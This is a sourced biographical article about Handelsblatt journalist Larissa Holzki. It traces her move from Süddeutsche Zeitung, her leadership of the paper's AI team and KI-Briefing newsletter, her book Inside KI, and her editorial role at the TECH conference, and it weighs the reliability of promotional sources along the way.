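# Larissa Holzki: career and AI journalism at Handelsblatt

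## How did Larissa Holzki become a technology reporter at Handelsblatt?

Larissa Holzki is a German technology journalist at the business daily Handelsblatt. She is editorial head of TECH, the paper's conference on Europe's technological future. She also reports on emerging technologies and their effects on business, society and geopolitics, according to *Larissa Holzki* (TECH by Handelsblatt).

The Handelsblatt Media Group publishes Handelsblatt, which covers business and finance. *Handelsblatt*, a page that the Swiss media company Tamedia wrote to attract advertisers, describes the paper's target readers as senior decision-makers and claims that its reports on new technologies help readers act in changing markets.

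Holzki trained at the Cologne School of Journalism and studied economics, social sciences and criminology. The only source for this, a speaker biography, names no university, degree or year. The school specialises in politics and business, and Berliner Festspiele's *Yasmine M’Barek* (2025), a profile of another graduate, gives its fuller name as the Cologne School of Political and Economic Journalism. Students can combine it with a university course. The University of Cologne's economics and social sciences faculty, which publishes *FAQ studies*, offers study in cooperation with the school, and aeroTELEGRAPH's *Laura Frommberg* describes an editor who attended both the school and the university and later wrote for Handelsblatt. Holzki's subjects would fit that route, but nothing confirms that she took it.

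She began her career at Süddeutsche Zeitung, the Munich daily, and moved to Handelsblatt in 2019, according to Bits & Pretzels, a Munich conference for founders and investors. Her biographies describe her only as a technology reporter, so her desk at either paper is unclear. She may have worked in Handelsblatt's corporates section, as at least one colleague who covered technology did. TECH by Handelsblatt's *Ina Karabasz* describes a former reporter in that section who specialised in telecommunications, technology and IT security.

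Nearly all of these career facts come from speaker biographies, which employers or the speakers themselves usually supply and organisers seldom check. The praise in them is promotional. Chatbot Summit's *Larissa Holzki*, for instance, ranks her among the most distinguished technology reporters in Germany. TECH's biography, Bits & Pretzels' *Larissa Holzki* and DLD's *Larissa Holzki*, from another Munich conference, all say in almost the same words that she now curates the conference's key themes, speakers and formats. They most likely share a text from Holzki or her employer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Job titles can also be out of date. A photo caption on DLD's page names her as head of the paper's artificial intelligence team, but the biography next to it puts that job in the past.

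A second biography supports her start at Süddeutsche Zeitung, her 2019 move and her reporting beats, but it is probably not an independent source. No second biography supports the account of her training. None of these details is implausible, and a newspaper has little reason to invent the year it hired someone.

Holzki covered start-ups, among other subjects, at Handelsblatt. According to Bits & Pretzels, she reported on one of the first generations of German "unicorns", start-ups valued at a billion dollars or more. In June 2021, when the software company Celonis was valued at $11 billion, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2021) cited Handelsblatt's count of only 14 other German start-ups then valued above $1 billion. They included Lilium, which was developing an electric flying taxi, and Personio, which sells human-resources software to small and mid-sized companies.

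Her other beat was the defence industry, where she looked at how AI, drones and robots were changing the business. AI was also relevant to her start-up beat, since TUM's article on Celonis credited AI with making processes more efficient. The biographies don't connect these beats to her later AI job, though the beats may well have led her to specialise in AI. They also don't date the beats, so her defence reporting could have overlapped with her time leading the AI team.

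## How did she come to lead the paper's AI team and newsletter?

Sebastian Matthes, Handelsblatt's editor-in-chief, announced the AI team on 30 June 2023 in a postscript to the editorial of the paper's special issue on AI, *Aufbruch in eine neue Zeit* (roughly "Setting out into a new era"). He wrote that the issue was only the start of more intensive AI coverage, and that the paper was therefore founding a team under Larissa Holzki. The team would write about the most important developments across departments, develop a new AI newsletter and inform readers regularly in new live formats.

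Matthes didn't explain why he chose Holzki, and the reason isn't in her biographies either. More information is available about why the paper wanted a team, partly because it was selling advertising around its AI coverage at the time.

### The June 2023 campaign

iq media marketing, the Handelsblatt Media Group's advertising company, used Handelsblatt's May 2023 brochure *Künstliche Intelligenz Offensive* to sell advertising space in a week of AI coverage planned for 26 to 30 June. In the brochure, Matthes predicted that AI would cause the biggest disruption since the industrial revolution and change everyday life, business models and whole companies.

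According to the brochure, Handelsblatt had published more than 400 articles on AI in the previous twelve months, more than one a day. So its AI coverage must predate Holzki's team. With the team, the paper probably made one group responsible for a subject that reporters on several desks were already covering.

There was also a commercial case. According to the brochure, about 80% of readers planned to invest in AI and other future technologies, and 87% had done so in the past two years. The brochure cites no survey for either figure, and an advertising company has an incentive to present readers as likely buyers. A year later, in *Handelsblatt Highlight Woche KI* (2024), iq media put the share of readers planning to invest in future technologies lower, at 72%, this time citing two readership surveys.

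The campaign covered the printed paper, website, app, newsletters and podcasts, with lunch talks for executives and a conference in Munich to follow in November. Advertisers could book a double page in the special issue for €175,600. For €200,000, one company could become the new AI newsletter's exclusive partner for twelve months, with its name under the title and a paid article inside. According to the brochure, editorial content stays independent.

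iq media was offering the newsletter to sponsors about seven weeks before Matthes announced the people who would develop it. The sales brochure doesn't mention Holzki or an AI team. The newsletter may have been planned before the team, although a sales brochure has little reason to mention staffing.

iq media had planned a special issue of 96 pages, and Handelsblatt printed 80. The cover offered 50 answers to questions about the future, such as which jobs would remain and whether AI could make people rich or even immortal. Inside were articles on companies' AI strategies, machines that read thoughts, Estonian start-ups and whether AI could become conscious. One reporter, Felix Holtermann, described trying to make himself immortal with AI. Holzki has no byline in the opening pages, where her name appears only in the postscript.

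Matthes's editorial gives some idea of how the paper saw AI when the team began. He expected AI to become a "copilot" for doctors, clerks and scientists, and he thought Germany understood the opportunities poorly. The newsroom was discussing what would be left for people once AI did much of the knowledge work. His answer was creativity, because he thought language models could reproduce and recombine existing material but couldn't create anything new. He limited that judgement to the technology of the time.

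A timeline in iq media's 2024 presentation lists the team, the AI week, the special issue and the newsletter, but gives only two dates, June and August 2023. August must be when the newsletter launched, because Matthes's editorial of 30 June described it as something the team had yet to develop, and the May brochure had scheduled it for the third quarter. June must then be the date of the campaign and the team's announcement. It is less clear when the team started work.

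### What the team did

A biography on the site of TECH by Handelsblatt, written while Holzki still had the job, describes the team as a "strategic project" alongside the large politics, companies and finance departments. The team's purpose was to support the technological transformation through AI "across all departments", which could mean reporting on AI for every department or helping every department to use it.

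Matthes's postscript suggests that the team's job was reporting, since he wanted it to write about AI developments. Holzki also kept reporting herself; Chatbot Summit, a conference where she spoke, lists her as team lead and reporter. Someone else seems to be responsible for AI tools in the newsroom, at least now. Handelsblatt's *Charlotte Haunhorst*, a profile of the paper's head of digital, describes the use of AI in editorial work as a particular focus of her job.

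A business paper has good reason to want a team that works across departments. The May brochure sorted the special issue's subjects into three groups: how AI changes politics, what it means for work and companies, and what it does to financial markets. These match the paper's three large departments almost exactly. A law on AI, for instance, can matter to all three, so it would not clearly belong to any one of them.

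The biographies don't give the team's size, name its other members or explain who decided when the team and a department both wanted a story, so it is harder to establish how the arrangement worked day to day. Descriptions of Holzki's rank also vary. The TECH page gives her title as head of the AI "department", while the text below it describes a team and a project.

Matthes had also promised live formats, but the team's role in them is uncertain. Handelsblatt planned a streamed panel for subscribers on practical uses of AI for 4 June 2024, during a second AI week. Kevin Knitterscheidt, who ran the podcast, live and video department, was to lead the discussion, according to iq media's presentation. Holzki appears in that presentation only as the head of the new team in 2023.

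The second AI week, from 3 to 7 June 2024, had a narrower focus than the first in 2023, when the paper covered how AI would affect the world. Each day, the paper devoted at least a double page to AI's effects on one field: supply chains, insurance, robotics, security, and medicine and health.

iq media also calls Holzki's group the first AI team in a German newsroom. This claim is weak. It comes from a presentation meant to sell advertising, and no independent source confirms it. Matthes, who had an obvious chance to boast when he announced the team, made no such claim. Much also depends on what counts as an AI team, because a newsroom could have had people building AI tools, or several reporters covering AI, without giving them that name. The claim may be true, but it shouldn't appear in a biography of Holzki as a fact.

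### The KI-Briefing and its readers

The team's newsletter, the Handelsblatt KI-Briefing, is free. It comes out every Friday at 3 pm, according to the publisher's description in *Handelsblatt KI-Briefing*, an entry in Pod Engine's podcast directory. The May 2023 brochure showed a mock-up dated a Monday, so either the paper later changed the day or the mock-up's date wasn't meant to show the publication day.

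The newsletter covers the week's main AI news, what people in the field are talking about, and how new products affect companies and work. It links to Handelsblatt's longer reports, gives advice on using AI, and introduces people in the field whom readers should know. This suits the company decision-makers for whom the newsletter was originally planned, who may need to choose software or set rules for their staff and probably want practical help as well as news.

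Holzki was clearly the public face of the KI-Briefing, but it is unclear how much of it she wrote. Chatbot Summit calls it "the team's weekly newsletter", while podcast directories credit the audio version to her alone.

The two published figures for its audience are far apart. The table sets them beside iq media's figures for the paper's other newsletters.

| Newsletter | Audience | Date | Source |
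|---|---|---|---|
| KI-Briefing | over 34,000 recipients | February 2024 | iq media |
| KI-Briefing | more than 150,000 subscribers | "after five months" | Chatbot Summit |
| Morning Briefing | about 455,000 recipients | March 2024 | iq media |
| All Handelsblatt newsletters | 1.1 million subscribers | March 2024 | iq media |

Five months after an August 2023 launch is about January 2024, so the two KI-Briefing figures are from nearly the same time. Yet one is more than four times the other, and growth can't explain the gap because the smaller figure is the later one.

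The two sources may have counted different things. "Recipients" probably means the email addresses that receive an issue, while "subscribers" could include people who follow the newsletter elsewhere, such as on a social network. The biography's five months may also start after the launch, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

Both figures are open to doubt. The biography is undated and promotional, and its figure would give a five-month-old newsletter on a single subject a third of the Morning Briefing's audience. But growth that fast isn't impossible, since the sponsor's package included a campaign for the newsletter in print, online and in the paper's other newsletters, two of which had about 450,000 recipients each. The advertising company has little reason to understate an audience, but it could be using an old or partial count, and its newsletter figures come from the publisher with no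 outside audit. Neither figure is safe to use alone until Handelsblatt provides a dated count that explains who was included.

### The podcast version

The KI-Briefing became a podcast in 2024, probably on 11 June. Pod Engine gives the start date as "6/11/2024", which could also mean 6 November, but the site writes its other dates with the month first. It also lists 86 episodes, and a weekly show that began in November 2024 would have produced fewer than 60 by the time it ended a year later.

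An AI voice apparently read at least some of the episodes. Rephonic, another podcast directory, lists Holzki as host in its entry *Handelsblatt KI-Briefing* and reproduces five listener reviews, four of which complain about the artificial voice. One reviewer identified it as an AI version of "L.H.", found it monotonous and asked for real speech or a better AI. Another wondered why a person couldn't record ten minutes of text. A third liked the subjects but couldn't bear the voice.

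These reviews are a poor guide to what listeners thought overall. The show averages 4.1 out of 5 from 141 ratings on Rephonic, so most people who rated it were fairly happy. A newsletter about using AI at work was a natural place to try a synthetic voice, but the complaints show that the voice spoiled the journalism for some listeners.

Handelsblatt ended the podcast version in November 2025 and directed listeners to Handelsblatt Disrupt, its weekly interview podcast. The publisher's description gives no reason. The old feed carried at least three more episodes in December, each with a title telling listeners to switch:

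- On 5 December, Katrin Lehmann, chief information officer of Mercedes-Benz, talked about getting half of the carmaker's roughly 175,000 employees to use AI.
- On 15 December, Mats Agervi, chief executive of the innovation network Combient, explained how about three dozen large companies work together on technological problems.
- On 19 December, Alexander Rinke, co-head of the software company Celonis, discussed why so many AI projects show no measurable success.

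All three interviews were about large companies trying to make AI useful, a subject the newsletter had covered from the start. Its format had changed much more, from a short news bulletin to a conversation with an executive.

The newsletter outlasted the podcast. The description announcing the podcast's end still gives the newsletter's Friday schedule in the present tense, and it directs readers to Handelsblatt's website, where an AI voice reads the newsletter aloud.

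### Who took over?

Holzki had left the AI team by the DLD Munich 2026 conference, where a photo caption from DLD lists her affiliation as TECH by Handelsblatt. A 2026 profile from WeAreDevelopers, which organises events for software developers, also describes her leadership of the team as past. Neither gives the date she left. She may have left around the time the podcast ended, but there is no evidence that the two are connected.

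No source names her successor as head of the team or of the newsletter. Haunhorst oversees newsletters and podcasts, presumably including the KI-Briefing, but that is a different job from editing it, and her profile doesn't mention the KI-Briefing or the AI team.

Several Handelsblatt reporters covered AI after Holzki moved. In February 2026, the paper published two pieces by Lina Knees, one of them written with Stephan Scheuer, based on interviews with Peter Steinberger, the developer of the AI agent system Open Claw. Three other reporters wrote about AI in factories that month, and Mathias Peer covered a summit in New Delhi. Any of them might have belonged to the AI team, but their bylines don't show whether they did. Handelsblatt may also have returned the subject to its departments instead of replacing Holzki.

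## How has she presented AI in her book, podcast and conference work?

Holzki was still leading the AI team when she and Stephan Scheuer, a Handelsblatt colleague, published *Inside KI* (Herder, 2024). Its subtitle translates as "how artificial intelligence and its pioneers are revolutionising our lives and work".

The library record gives the book's publication year but not the month. Chatbot Summit's biography of Holzki mentions the book alongside a newsletter figure from about January 2024, so the book may have come out early in the year. This is weak evidence, because the biography could have been written later using an old figure.

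### The argument of *Inside KI*

Herder advertises the book with the line "Why AI has no clue and can still do everything". In the rest of its description, reproduced on the book site LoveReading, the publisher says that AI began to write and speak like a human being in 2023 and will change how people live and work as much as the internet did, although the extent of the innovations is still a matter of guesswork. Herder argues that people can steer this revolution in their own interest only if they know and understand both the technology and its pioneers, so Holzki and Scheuer introduce the leading figures in Silicon Valley and Europe and explain how to respond.

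The starting date is slightly late, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison with the internet is more modest than Matthes's comparison with the industrial revolution.

The claim about steering AI is more interesting, but only the need to understand the technology is obvious. A politician who doesn't know why chatbots invent facts will probably write poor rules for them. It is less clear why the public needs to understand the pioneers. Knowing what a founder believes may help predict what the company will do next, but it doesn't give outsiders any power over the company, as laws and customers' choices can. One could also argue that money, computing power and competition between companies shape AI more than any individual does, though anyone publishing a book of portraits has an obvious interest in the opposite view.

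This is a sales text, though, and Holzki may not have written any of it. It names none of the people in the book and none of the book's recommended responses. It mentions only Silicon Valley and Europe, which is a little surprising because Scheuer's earlier subject was China, but the book may well cover China too.

There is also an audiobook, for which Audible credits a narrator, Patrick Twinem.

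### From the AI team to TECH

Holzki probably moved from the AI team to TECH between the end of September 2025 and mid-January 2026. An older Bits & Pretzels page lists her as "Tech Reporter & Team Lead AI" and shows four sessions on Monday 29 and Tuesday 30 September, two of them at a summit for chief information officers. The page gives no year, but the weekdays fit 2025. The DLD photo caption that places her with TECH comes from the conference of 15 to 17 January 2026.

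The later date is more certain than the earlier one, because the Bits & Pretzels text seems to date from soon after the newsletter began. She could therefore have changed jobs before September. If the title was correct, someone else was in editorial charge of the first TECH convention in May 2025, and the 2026 convention was her first in the role.

As the conference's editorial head, Holzki chooses its themes, speakers and formats, and she also appears on stage. The TECH by Handelsblatt programme for 2 June 2026 lists a ten-minute wrap-up and farewell by her and Dale Rickert, a colleague from TECH. She is also still a reporter for Handelsblatt, so she covers the technology industry while running an event that depends on it.

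### TECH and its founding partner

Handelsblatt founded TECH with Schwarz Digits, the digital division of the Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland. Schwarz Digits sells cloud services to other businesses. In its press release of 19 November, the Handelsblatt Media Group (2024) named the company "Founding Partner" and said it would play a key role in shaping the initiative.

The name originally stood for Technology Experience Convention Heilbronn, after the city in south-west Germany that hosts the event. The organisers planned the first convention for 25 to 27 May 2025 in a temporary "mobile city" on a fairground, and expected about 1,000 decision-makers from politics, business and science. They wanted to answer questions about Europe's future in AI, robotics, quantum computing, space and biotechnology, such as how competitive European companies are and which technologies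 the continent needs for its own security and sovereignty.

Schwarz Digits has a commercial interest in that last question, because European companies that worry about depending on American cloud providers are potential customers for a German one. In the press release, the division's co-chief executive, Rolf Schumann, said TECH would strengthen Europe's sovereignty in digitalisation and AI. He may be right, and many people with no commercial interest agree with him, but a conference that treats sovereignty as urgent also helps his business.

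TECH's founding initiators included Boston Consulting Group and the software companies SAP and Dassault Systèmes. Horváth, a management consultancy, was to support and develop particular strands of the programme as "thematic partner", a role similar to Holzki's current responsibility for the themes. The press release doesn't explain who decides if an editor and a partner disagree about a subject or a speaker.

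It also contains no rule on editorial independence. The 2023 brochure that offered the KI-Briefing to sponsors did at least promise that editorial content would stay independent. Handelsblatt may have such a rule for TECH in its contracts or its general editorial guidelines, and there is no evidence that a partner has dictated any session. Still, readers of Holzki's reporting on Schwarz Digits or SAP have good reason to want to know about the connection.

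Besides its annual event, TECH offers newsletters, online talks, white papers and workshops throughout the year to companies that buy at least three licences. The journalist Felix Zeltner hosts its podcast, *The Optimist*, whose description gives TECH's mission as creating a "cluster of optimism" among Europe's most influential leaders. This is an odd aim for a newspaper's conference, because a journalist should be free to conclude that a technology is overrated or dangerous. But it is the platform's slogan, and Holzki could still run a sceptical session under it.

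### Handelsblatt Disrupt

Holzki's podcast is Handelsblatt Disrupt, which comes out every Friday, according to the podcasting news site Podnews. She took over the show when it was already established. By May 2026 it was seven years old and had 370 episodes, according to its directory entry on Rephonic.

Holzki probably took over as host of Disrupt between September 2025 and April 2026, judging by listener reviews on Rephonic. In about September, a listener complained about a male host who wouldn't let guests finish, although German speakers sometimes use the masculine form for a host of either sex. In April, a reviewer praised Holzki by name for her knowledge and for the trust she builds with the people she interviews. She may have started in November, when the KI-Briefing podcast began sending its listeners to Disrupt.

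Her predecessor was probably Matthes. Around December 2025, a listener complained that the Disrupt feed had carried an episode of *Meckel & Matthes*, a new podcast he presents with the journalist and communication scholar Miriam Meckel. A host who leaves for a new show has good reason to advertise it to his old audience, but the paper could also have promoted its editor-in-chief's podcast there for other reasons.

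The four newest episodes in May 2026 give an idea of the show's range:

- One was about world models, AI systems meant to represent how the physical world works.
- One dealt with robots and the shortage of skilled workers.
- One described how drones had changed the war in Ukraine, close to the defence reporting Holzki did earlier.
- In one, she interviewed Ilse Henne, a manager at the industrial group Thyssenkrupp, about Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz and its effect on supplies of raw materials.

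World models are the most technical of these subjects. While a language model learns by predicting text, a world model predicts how a scene will change, for example whether a cup will fall if a robot pushes it towards the edge of a table. A robot with a good world model could test an action in simulation before carrying it out. The episode's description goes further and presents the idea as AI that can "understand" the world and recreate it. But a system could predict a falling cup very well without understanding anything, and Herder's line about AI that has no clue and can still do everything depends on this distinction between predicting and understanding. The description mentions the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun because they work on world models, which doesn't mean that either was a guest.

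The robotics episode starts from the employer's side of the problem. According to its description, robots can already do somersaults and clean kitchens, and should soon work on assembly lines, where they could help an ageing society that lacks skilled workers. This is a reasonable way to introduce the subject to a business audience, though someone who already works on an assembly line might want to start with the risk of losing their job.

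The description of the drone episode is less careful. It says that the front was only as wide as a rifle's range at the start of the war, while armed drones now hit targets up to 20 kilometres away. Drones have made a much deeper strip of land dangerous, but both armies had artillery from the beginning, and it reaches far beyond rifle range.

Such descriptions are meant to attract listeners, and someone other than Holzki may write them. They indicate which subjects the show picks, but her questions and her guests' answers are in the recordings.

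### Three panels at DLD

Holzki has also discussed AI on stage at three DLD events. At the first, DLD's AI summit on 7 September 2023, she moderated *Synergizing AI Innovation*, a panel on new AI products, their uses in business and the rules for them. Her guests were Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament; Ewa Duerr, who led product management for cloud AI at Google; and Peter Robejsek, head of Mastercard in Germany.

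The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act at the time. In a separate talk on the act that day, Maydell argued for a middle way between regulation and the freedom to innovate, according to DLD's summary. Holzki moderated the other session, but that doesn't mean she shares Maydell's position.

The second panel, DLD's *Designed by Intelligence*, was about creativity. It was part of the DLD Future Hub, held from 9 to 11 September 2025, and probably took place on one of the last two days, which DLD reserved for AI. Holzki spoke with Anders Warming, who runs BMW's design studio Designworks, and Harry Yeff, an artist who makes vocal performances with AI. According to DLD's summary, the discussion made clear that AI's real potential in art and design is to complement human intuition, not replace it.

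This is close to what Matthes wrote about creativity in 2023, but it is a weaker claim, because AI can complement a designer and still reduce the number of designers a company needs. Warming and Yeff are both successful and chose to work with AI or lead teams in an industry that uses it. An illustrator who had lost commissions to an image generator might have disagreed with them.

By January 2026, the subject was how to get whole companies to use AI. Holzki appeared on the DLD panel *Redefining Success with AI* with Elke Reichart, the board member responsible for digitalisation at the chipmaker Infineon; Niklas Harzheim of OpenAI; and Nicole Büttner, founder of the AI company Merantix Momentum. According to DLD, the panel's core message was that companies should break down the barriers between departments and move from isolated pilot projects to adoption across the whole business.

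That may be good advice. A pilot in one department can easily fail because the data it needs belongs to another. But Harzheim leads OpenAI's sales strategy for digital industries in the German-speaking countries, and Büttner's company builds AI systems for clients, so both benefit when customers stop experimenting and start buying. A pilot can also fail because the tool isn't useful enough, and wider adoption would then only make the mistake more expensive. A month earlier, Alexander Rinke of Celonis had told Handelsblatt's listeners about disappointing AI projects.

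### Her own views

None of the biographies, event pages or podcast listings quotes Holzki's opinion on AI risk, safety, regulation or Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The newer Bits & Pretzels biography comes closest to a personal statement, with a promotional, third-person line describing her as passionate about innovation and about building a community around the people who drive it. Her signed articles and the text of *Inside KI* are better places to look for her views.
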